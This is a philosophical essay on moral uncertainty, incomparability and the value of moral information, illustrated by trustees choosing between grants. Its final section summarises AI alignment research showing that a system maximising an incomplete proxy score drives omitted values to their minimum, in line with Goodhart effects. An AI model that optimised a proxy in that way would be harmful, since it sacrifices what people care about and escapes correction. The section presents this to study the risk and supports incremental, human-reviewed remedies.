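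Holly Smith has shown that rules about probabilities can have the same problem. In her example, a doctor named Harry must choose between three treatments. Each might cure his patient, but in the worst case the patient would lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second or the right hand with the third. Losing the right hand would be worst. Harry doesn't know any of the probabilities. A colleague who does know them tells him that risking the foot is not the best bet, but doesn't tell him which of the other treatments is. Risking the foot may still seem sensible, although Harry now knows that a well-informed calculation would rule it out. Mason replies that the example doesn't work against a rule that uses Harry's own beliefs, because the colleague's remark doesn't change which treatment is the best bet *for him*.

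Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguishes what makes acts right from how to decide what to do, which is one way to keep these questions apart from the account itself. He was answering critics who thought that a theory must be wrong if people can't use it. A Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), goes through several of their arguments. One is that someone who stopped to compare consequences while a man was drowning would in effect have chosen to let him drown. Another is that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent calculator would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Bales thinks that these arguments mistake a theory of what makes acts right for a set of instructions. Promoting the best outcome may require people to follow simple rules such as "Keep your promises" and seldom consult the theory.

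The distinction is a good defence of the account's truth, but someone still has to find the instructions. Jackson would not accept leaving that job to someone else, since he thinks that "the passage to action is the very business of ethics". The trustees would probably agree with him, because they wanted an account in order to make a grant.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Lenman thinks people's ignorance of the facts goes much deeper than Jill's. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) lay out his argument, which first appeared in 2000. Many of the most important things people do affect who will later exist, and so do a great many trivial things, because a tiny change in timing can alter who is conceived. The new people have children and affect the timing of other people's lives, until the foreseeable consequences of the original act are a minute part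 of the total. A patient the clinic cures might have a distant descendant who starts a war, or one who prevents it. The trustees can foresee that C will score 50 more than B, but this is almost nothing compared with the hidden effects, which could amount to millions of years of life gained or lost, and nobody can guess which.

An essay that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, defends the obvious reply that hidden effects give no reason either way. If funding C instead of B is as likely to lead to ten million extra years of healthy life as to ten million fewer, these possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and the choice depends on the foreseeable 50. Lenman objects that treating the good and bad possibilities as equally likely is an assumption, and he doubts that complete ignorance can justify it.

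Greaves also describes what she calls the new problem of cluelessness, in which people have some evidence about the distant effects but can't tell which option it favors. Saving lives now may make a later population larger or smaller, and a larger population may bring more inventions or more famine. These considerations don't cancel out as neatly as equal chances of benefit and harm would. Greaves adds that the problem is as bad for other plausible moral theories as for consequentialism, since all of them give consequences some importance.

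Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, is more optimistic for statistical reasons. Nobody can trace all the effects of one act, but some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so people have reason to adopt strategies based on those patterns. This seems right about patterns with a long record, such as keeping the peace and preventing disease, but the trustees have less evidence when they compare a flood barrier with a farming reform.

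Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Even if people could never know what the world is like, it would not follow that there is no world. In the same way, an account of the good could be true even if most of the outcomes it ranks were unknowable. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects the account because of Lenman's argument, but it offers little help to someone who hoped to use the account.

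In some cases there may not even be a fact about what a grant would have led to. The fund can make only one grant, so comparing the grants means asking what *would* have happened if it had chosen differently. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek argues that this relies on a dubious assumption about such facts. If the world is partly a matter of chance, the barrier might have led to any of a vast number of futures, and perhaps none of them is the one it would have led to. Even if a complete account ranked all these futures, the trustees would still have to work out how to compare the grants.

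### Pairs that the account calls incomparable

The trustees' account might also have been one without an exchange rate between hens and human years. It would then list A and C as incomparable. The usual reason for believing that some pairs of outcomes are like this is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, among others, have discussed:

1. The clinic's 100 healthy years are neither better nor worse than relieving 10,000 hens.
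2. If the clinic offered 101 years, that would be better than 100.
3. But 101 years would still not be better than relieving the hens.
4. If 100 years and relieving the hens were *equally* good, anything better than the 100 years would also be better than relieving the hens.
5. So the two are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

The weak point is that ignorance of *h* would look much the same. Suppose *h* is exactly 0.01. The clinic and the reform then both score 100, and one extra year makes the clinic better. But a trustee who knew only that *h* was between 0.005 and 0.02 would have no confidence in any of these comparisons, and the extra year would hardly change her mind. She might easily report her uncertainty as "neither is better". John Broome has suggested that many of these cases involve vagueness, so that it is indeterminate whether one option is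 better. Chang thinks instead that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A complete account would settle which of these explanations applied to A and C, because it would specify whether there was an *h* to know.

A complete account still wouldn't determine which grant to choose. The trustees could presumably fund either, but a series of such choices can leave them with a worse option than one they gave up. Suppose they have agreed to fund the clinic at 101 years of healthy life. They may switch to the hen reform, since it isn't worse. They may then switch from the reform to a clinic that offers only 100 years, since that isn't worse than the reform. The account permits each switch, yet they have lost a year of healthy life for nothing. To avoid this, they need a rule about sequences of choices, such as "Never end up with something worse than you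 could have kept", which a ranking of pairs doesn't include.

Incomparability also makes it harder to deal with unknown facts. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, scores can't represent a ranking with incomparable pairs, and without scores there is no expected value to calculate. We can adapt an example from Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar" (2010). A coin toss has put grant A in one of two sealed envelopes and grant C in the other, and the trustees have to pick one. Somebody then adds an extra year of healthy life to the first envelope. It seems obvious that they should pick the first, since it gives them the same chance of each grant plus an extra year. But however the coin landed, the first envelope's contents are not better than the second's. It holds either the clinic and an extra year, which is incomparable with the reform, or the reform and an extra year, which (let us suppose) is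 incomparable with the clinic. Taking the extra year still seems more sensible to most people. If they are right, the trustees can have a reason to prefer one envelope even though they know it won't give them a better outcome.

### Why anyone should follow it

Even if none of these difficulties arose and a trustee knew for certain that C would have the best outcome, she might still ask why she should fund it. This could partly be an ordinary question about the right, such as how much a promise to the clinic would have mattered.

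But someone could accept that she *ought* to fund C and still feel that something was unanswered. Christine Korsgaard asks "what justifies the claims that morality makes on us" and calls this the normative question. She thinks an answer has to satisfy the person who is asking. If a trustee doubts whether she really must do what morality requires, it won't help to tell her that ignoring it would be morally bad, because she also doubts whether that matters. Parfit replied that nobody can sensibly wonder whether she should do what she should do. Risberg accepts this but thinks the reply misses the trustee's doubt, which she has expressed badly.

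The doubt is easier to see with Eklund's communities, which guide their decisions by a different word. Suppose one of them uses "good\*" and has a complete and correct account of what is good\*, but this account sets *f* at 0.5 and *h* at 0.001. Their fund would choose the clinic where ours would choose the hens. Neither community has made a mistake about the facts or about the meaning of its own word. Is there any further question about which fund is choosing well?

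We can't answer by saying that we ought to go by what is good, because by their standards they ought\* to go by what is good\*. Jill faces a similar problem in Michael Zimmerman's variation on her case. She learns that she objectively ought to give one drug, subjectively (by her own beliefs) ought to give another, and prospectively (by the evidence available to her) ought to give the third. She then asks which "ought" she ought to act on. Risberg argues that nothing can break this tie. A descriptive fact, such as which "ought" people usually follow, is irrelevant, and a normative fact would raise the same problem, since each "ought" could have its own tie-breaker.

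Risberg concludes that the remaining question is *what to do*, which is not a question about any fact and which a person answers by forming an intention. Justin Clarke-Doane has defended a similar view of Eklund's case. The idea comes from Gibbard, but Gibbard treats moral judgements themselves as plans. Risberg thinks they are ordinary beliefs, which can be true or false, and that only the final practical question is answered by an intention. He therefore avoids the difficulty expressivists have in explaining degrees of moral certainty.

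Some philosophers think Eklund's case makes no sense, because any word with the role of "good" would apply to the same things as our word does. Risberg therefore gives another argument that doesn't need a second community. Suppose telling a lie would prevent great suffering, but you learn, to your surprise, that you must never lie. All things considered, you ought to let the suffering happen. You could go along with this or decide to lie anyway. You could also be undecided, even though you know exactly what you ought to do.

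This shows that knowing what one ought to do is different from having decided to do it. It is less clear that the undecided person still has a question. A critic could say that she has the answer and is failing to act on it, like someone who knows she ought to get up but stays in bed. Risberg would reply that we can also ask whether to be consistent. Either way, no account of the good could make up her mind for her, so its failure to do so is hardly a defect.

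Naturalists can say much the same. Railton's view of the knave implies that no description could make someone care about other people's good. In Eklund's case, a naturalist can say that the two words pick out two natural properties and that, once people have described both, there is nothing more to find out. Dunaway would add that if one of the properties is much more eligible for words to refer to, both words may refer to it, in which case one community's account is wrong. Parfit would object that a natural fact could not give anyone a reason, but this is an objection to naturalism itself. A naturalist who rejects it can adopt Risberg's answer, since Risberg's view of the practical question doesn't depend on what sort of property goodness is.

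### How anyone would recognise it

The trustees have so far simply known that their account was correct. They could not have learned this just by reading it, because someone can understand that C scores highest on the formula and still wonder whether C is best. Moore made this point about definitions in general. The trustees would have to test the account against moral judgements they already trusted.

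John Rawls described the standard way of doing this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. People start with their considered judgements, those made calmly, with relevant information and without a personal stake. They look for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and continue until their principles and judgements agree.

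For example, setting *h* at 0.02 implies that relieving 2,500 hens is exactly as good as giving one person 50 more years of healthy life. The second trustee is confident that saving the person would be much better. She could lower *h* to 0.01, so that it would take 5,000 hens to match the person. C would then score only 100, and B would be the best grant. Or she could give up her judgement about the person, perhaps because she notices that she made it without thinking about the hens. She could also change the form of the account by adding a separate term for preventing a death. She would need to check the further implications of each change. To reach what philosophers call *wide* reflective equilibrium, she would also consider rival accounts, and theories about where her judgements came from, such as the argument that evolution gave people little feeling for hens.

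This can look viciously circular, because the judgements support the account and the account then corrects the judgements. Nelson Goodman noticed the same circle in logic in 1955. People reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change, and they change a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept. Goodman thought this mutual adjustment was the only justification either needed. The circle at least differs from an argument that assumes its own conclusion, since a proposed account can fail, as when the second trustee found a reason to doubt the formula.

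Richard Brandt objected, more seriously, that one coherent set of fictions is no better than another. If the trustee's starting judgements have no credibility of their own, making them consistent won't give them any. Scientists can usually explain how their observations depend on what they observe. Street's argument about evolution is a reason to doubt that anyone can do this for judgements about mind-independent value, and error theorists would say that the trustee is merely making false beliefs consistent. The objection has less force against people who think that value depends on our attitudes, because for them the judgements are part of what makes an account correct. But they have to accept that a trustee who started with different judgements could reach a different equilibrium, with a different *f* and *h*, without being mistaken.

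So the circle isn't vicious, but it can't make the account more reliable than the judgements that go into it. This matters most in difficult cases. People are fairly confident that it is better to relieve 10,000 hens than 5,000, and any sensible account will imply this. But they want an account for choices like the one between the barrier and the reform, where their own judgement is weak and so gives them the least to test the account against. Many accounts could fit every confident judgement and still give different answers about the grants.

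Something similar happened with temperature. At first, people had to judge thermometers partly by whether their readings matched how hot or cold things felt. Later they trusted thermometers over their skin, and used them in furnaces nobody could touch. They had good reason to, because different kinds of thermometer gave similar readings and physicists could explain how they worked. The trustees would want comparable evidence before trusting an account over their own judgement about the hens. Agreement among people who began with very different moral views would be some such evidence, provided they had not simply influenced one another.

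## What a partial account would buy

The trustees might trust part of an account long before they trust the rest. Suppose they work through the arguments about future people and decide that *f* lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1, but reach no conclusion about *h*. The barrier then scores between 120 and 150. The clinic scores 100, so they can rule it out without settling anything about hens.

We can model a partial account as the set of value functions it doesn't rule out. A value function gives every outcome a score, as the trustees' formula does once someone fills in *f* and *h*. A complete account that assigns numbers leaves only one such function. Under the unanimity rule, a partial account settles that one option is better than another if every function in its set ranks the first higher.

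C scores 10,000*h*, so it is certain to beat B only if *h* is above 0.015 and certain to lose only if *h* is below 0.012. The full picture, with *f* between 0.8 and 1, is:

| What the trustees know about *h* | What the rule settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | B beats A |
| Below 0.01 | B beats A, and A beats C |
| Between 0.01 and 0.012 | B beats C, and C beats A |
| Between 0.012 and 0.015 | B and C both beat A |
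| Above 0.015 | C beats B, and B beats A |

If they learned only that *h* was below 0.012, they could fund the barrier and stop there without knowing either weight exactly.

Comparing score ranges can miss some of what the rule settles. Suppose the trustees found an argument that the weight *h* is always 0.016 times the weight *f*. C would then score between 128 and 160, and B between 120 and 150. These ranges overlap, but C scores 160*f* and B scores 150*f*, so C wins on every allowed function.

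The rule needs no credences. It also doesn't need to put theories on a common scale, because multiplying all of one function's scores by 5 doesn't change how that function ranks the options. MacAskill and colleagues start from a similar thought. If every theory that someone takes seriously condemns one option and permits another, there is some reason not to choose the first, even if the true theory is one she has never considered and favours the first.

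But the rule often settles nothing. If the trustees also allow an *f* of 0.6, B might score only 90, and the clinic would no longer be ruled out. One eccentric function is enough to undo a comparison that all the others agree on. The rule also doesn't show whether an unsettled pair is incomparable or one option is better and the trustees don't know which.

The unanimity rule should not be extended to discard every option that no allowed function ranks first. When the doctor splits the medicine between the woman and the chimpanzee, she picks the second-best option on both of her theories. The unanimity rule doesn't exclude that option, because neither alternative is better on both.

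### Two theories built on partial agreement

Rawls relies on a partial account in *A Theory of Justice*. He asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own place in it or what they will want out of life. This leaves them with no obvious way to prefer one society to another, so Rawls gives them what he calls the thin theory of the good. It covers *primary goods*, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, which are useful for almost any plan of life. People behind the veil can therefore want more of these goods without knowing what their own plans will be.

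In the model, each plan of life is a value function, and Rawls thinks nearly all of them rank having more primary goods above having less. This shared ranking lets people who would never agree about the best way to live still agree on principles for living together.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's list of primary goods is less neutral than it looks. Money and liberty are more useful to someone with private ambitions than to someone whose idea of a good life depends on a certain kind of community, such as one where everybody shares a faith. Rawls replies that nobody has to take more of the primary goods than she wants. That works for a nun, who can give her income away, but it doesn't help the person who wants a shared faith, because her neighbours' liberty changes the society she has to live in.

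The thin theory also needs weights when one society offers more of one primary good and less of another. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority. For the other primary goods, he asks which combination the worst-off group would prefer, and admits that this takes some intuitive judgement. The trustees have the same difficulty with *f* and *h*. The theory also doesn't cover grant C, because hens don't have plans of life.

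Moorhouse and MacAskill's warning that agreement about useful things may run out applies here too. In their essay for Forethought, they imagine two people with different values who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Much further down, the next step towards one person's ideal future closes off the other's. A charitable fund today works on problems near the top of both lists.

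Amartya Sen's use of partial agreement is closer to the unanimity rule. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he considers whether the burning of Rome made Romans worse off overall, given that Nero enjoyed playing his fiddle while everyone else suffered. We can conclude that total welfare fell without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other people's losses, because every rate that anyone would seriously defend gives the same answer.

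*The Idea of Justice* (2009) applies the same approach to justice. Sen thinks political philosophers have spent too much effort describing a perfectly just society. We can tell that a society would be more just without slavery even if we have no idea what perfect justice would be, just as we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. Sen's method is to collect the rankings that survive open public discussion and keep the comparisons they share. Unlike the thin theory, this method isn't limited to what is useful for plans of life, so the hens' suffering counts if someone makes a good public case for them.

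Sen accepts that the shared ranking will have gaps. In his best-known example, three children want one flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a claim that survives discussion, and Sen doesn't think all three claims have to support the same answer. A critic can fairly say that people don't need a theory of justice to condemn slavery, and mostly want one for cases like the flute.

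John Simmons makes a different objection in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Just as someone who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak with a valley between her and the summit, a reform that makes society a little more just may put a much better society out of reach. We can't tell whether it does without some idea of what that better society is like. This seems right about reforms that are hard to undo, but less persuasive about most of what the fund does, since a year at the clinic is unlikely to prevent anything better later.

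### What moral information is worth

The fourth trustee, who divided her credence among three theories, may want to know how much effort a partial account is worth. MacAskill and colleagues answer such questions with a standard method from decision analysis, which they illustrate with the example of an ice-cream seller called Jonny.

Jonny can reserve a stall at the beach for $10. If it's sunny, he will sell fifty ice cream cones at a profit of $1 each, and if it rains he will sell none. He thinks the two equally likely, so reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. If he could buy a perfect forecast, he would reserve the stall only on a sunny day, and his expected profit before paying for the forecast would be 0.5 × $40 = $20. The forecast is therefore worth up to $5 to him. In general, the value of information is the expected value of the best choice made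 after learning it, minus the expected value of the best choice made now, and it is zero if the information could not change the choice.

As things stand, the fourth trustee's best choice is the clinic, which is worth 100. If she could learn the true theory before choosing, then:

1. There is a 0.35 chance that she would learn that only people now alive count, and she would get 100 from the clinic.
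2. There is a 0.45 chance that she would learn that all people count and hens don't, and she would get 150 from the barrier.
3. There is a 0.20 chance that she would learn that hens count too, and she would get 300 from the farming reform.

This comes to 35 + 67.5 + 60 = 162.5, so a complete answer is worth 62.5 to her.

Now suppose she could learn only whether future people count. If they don't, she funds the clinic and gets 100. If they do (a chance of 0.65), she still can't tell the other two theories apart. The barrier scores 150 on both of them, while the reform has an expected value of only about 92, because her credence that hens count has risen to about 0.31. She funds the barrier. The total is 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 150 = 132.5. The same method gives the value of learning only whether hens count:

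| What she learns before choosing | Expected value | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | | |
| Whether future people count | 132.5 | 32.5 | 52% |
| Whether hens count | 140 | 40 | 64% |
| Which theory is true | 162.5 | 62.5 | 100% |

Half of an account can thus be worth more than half as much as the whole. The question about hens is worth more to her than the question about future people because a yes about hens would make such a large difference, even though she thinks the answer is probably no. The two gains add up to 72.5, more than the 62.5 from the full account, because they overlap. On her theories, a yes about hens also settles the question about future people. So we can't value the parts of an account separately and add them up.

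Like her original choice, these figures depend on how we scale the theories' scores against each other. If we multiply the hens-too theory's scores by 5, she would fund the reform anyway, and learning whether future people count would bring only 34% of the full gain.

MacAskill and colleagues use more realistic numbers. The head of a foundation can spend $10 million on anti-malaria nets, which provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or on campaigns that spare 3,800 hens a life in cages for every $100. She is 99% sure that sparing the hens has no value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets are worth 100,000 healthy years and the campaigns have an expected value of 38,000 healthy years, so she should buy the nets.

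But if she could find out for certain about the hens, there is a 1% chance she would switch to a grant worth 3.8 million years, a gain of 3.7 million. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years on average, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the nets. If she had to pay for the research out of a fixed budget, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of that budget on it.

Nobody can buy certainty about hens, of course. MacAskill and colleagues suppose instead that she reads the philosophical literature and goes by the majority view. How much this is worth depends heavily on how often the majority is right:

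| How often the majority is right | Worth of the information | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million | 27% |
| 90% of the time | $2.3 million | 18.5% |
| 75% of the time | About $300,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% of the time | Nothing | 0% |

If the literature were 70% reliable, she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers concluded. A verdict in favour of the hens would raise her credence to only 2.3%, making the campaigns worth 87,400 years, still less than the nets. By the same arithmetic, the literature becomes worth reading once it is about 73% reliable.

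Their other example is about how long to study ethics before choosing a career. Sophie can become a lawyer and make life 30% better for 22 members of her family, or join a charity and save a hundred lives in poor countries. She is 95% confident that helping her family is a hundred times more important, and gives the remaining 5% to the view that everyone counts the same. Law has the higher expected value, 660 to 595. But perfect information would add another 467, because there is a 5% chance that it would lead her to choose the charity, which would then be worth 10,000. If she has forty years to work with, she should be willing to give up a little over sixteen of them to get that information. MacAskill and colleagues don't suggest that she study for that long. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years, and people often do the most good late in their careers, so a long delay would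 sacrifice more good.

The arithmetic in these examples is fine, but the conclusions depend on how reliable moral inquiry is, which is hard to estimate. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often studying ethics has changed your views in the past, and how much difference the changes made. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may only show that people are overconfident. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people probably do overreact to new arguments at times, but that self-interest and conformity also stop them from changing their minds when they should. Even so, a record of changed opinions shows how persuasive the arguments were, not how accurate they were. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgements, which is a reason to doubt that moral inquiry is as reliable as 90%.

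There also has to be something to learn. If error theory is true, or if the trustee's values are under-defined in Gloor's sense, her 0.20 isn't a chance of discovering that hens count.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that research into what matters is one of the most important priorities of our time. They point out that every past generation committed serious wrongs because of false moral views, and they estimate that less than 0.05% of the world's income is spent on working out what we ought to do. These are good reasons to expect that we have a lot left to learn, but weaker evidence that more spending would help us learn it.

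### What happens to whatever the account leaves out

A partial account can also do harm if people forget that it's partial. Suppose the trustees learn that *f* is 1, learn nothing about *h*, and decide to score grants by human years alone. This amounts to assuming that *h* is exactly zero, though they may think of it as setting the hens aside. A contractor then offers to improve the barrier to give 151 years instead of 150, paid for by leasing some of the land to a farm that will cage another 10,000 hens. The new plan scores one point more, so they accept it. Under the unanimity rule, they would first have had to rule out every *h* above 0.0001, which means being sure that a hen's suffering counts for less than an hour of healthy human life.

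One such trade might not matter much, but someone who keeps looking for a higher score will keep finding more, because harming hens doesn't lower the score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early formal statement of this danger for AI systems whose designers can specify only some of what they care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, a person's utility rises with each of them, and limited resources prevent them all from rising together. A machine maximises a score that rises with only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, since otherwise the machine could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards the score. The main theorem adds that, for any given level, the person's utility eventually falls below it if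 two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unachievable or has utility below that level, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and resources run out when 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty reaches 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That is a loss if she started with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if she started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. So a partial account doesn't always leave people worse off than before. Neth also thinks the first condition excludes too much, because it fails if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and omissions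 can clearly do damage then too.

Including everything in the score isn't enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study scores that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals served and how much customers enjoy them. With the wrong exchange rate, the manager's best-scoring plan can be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on enjoyment altogether. Likewise, the trustees could include the hens and still do badly with the wrong *h*. The paper's result shows that such scores exist whenever some efficient outcome is bad enough, but not that anyone is likely to adopt one.

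*A Theory of Justice* lists things that are useful for other ends, and treating such a list as complete carries a particular risk. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that values an intermediate state even slightly for its own sake can stay there and never go on to its real goal.

How much damage a bad score does also depends on how hard someone pursues it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pursuing it harder depends on how often the score and the goal differ greatly. If large gaps are common enough, raising the score further can stop helping the goal and even harm it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while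 a less capable one produces something valuable.

This is an argument for caution. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a strict form of it, in which the machine has to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so any gain in the score is a real gain. The trustees could do something similar by refusing any barrier that makes hens worse off, but it's much harder to protect things nobody has thought of. The strict version also rules out improvements to whatever the account omits, so trustees who followed it would never fund the farming reform.

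Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep revising the score. People choose the attributes that currently matter most, let the machine make a small change, and then choose again. The paper proves that this leads to steady improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. For the fund, it would mean making small grants, reviewing them often and avoiding anything it couldn't undo. This suits a clinic better than a flood barrier, because half a barrier may hold back no water. Waiting doesn't protect everyone, either. Laying hens live for about a year, so if the trustees put off the reform for five years and then learn that *h* is 0.02, it will be too late to help the hens that lived in cages in the meantime.
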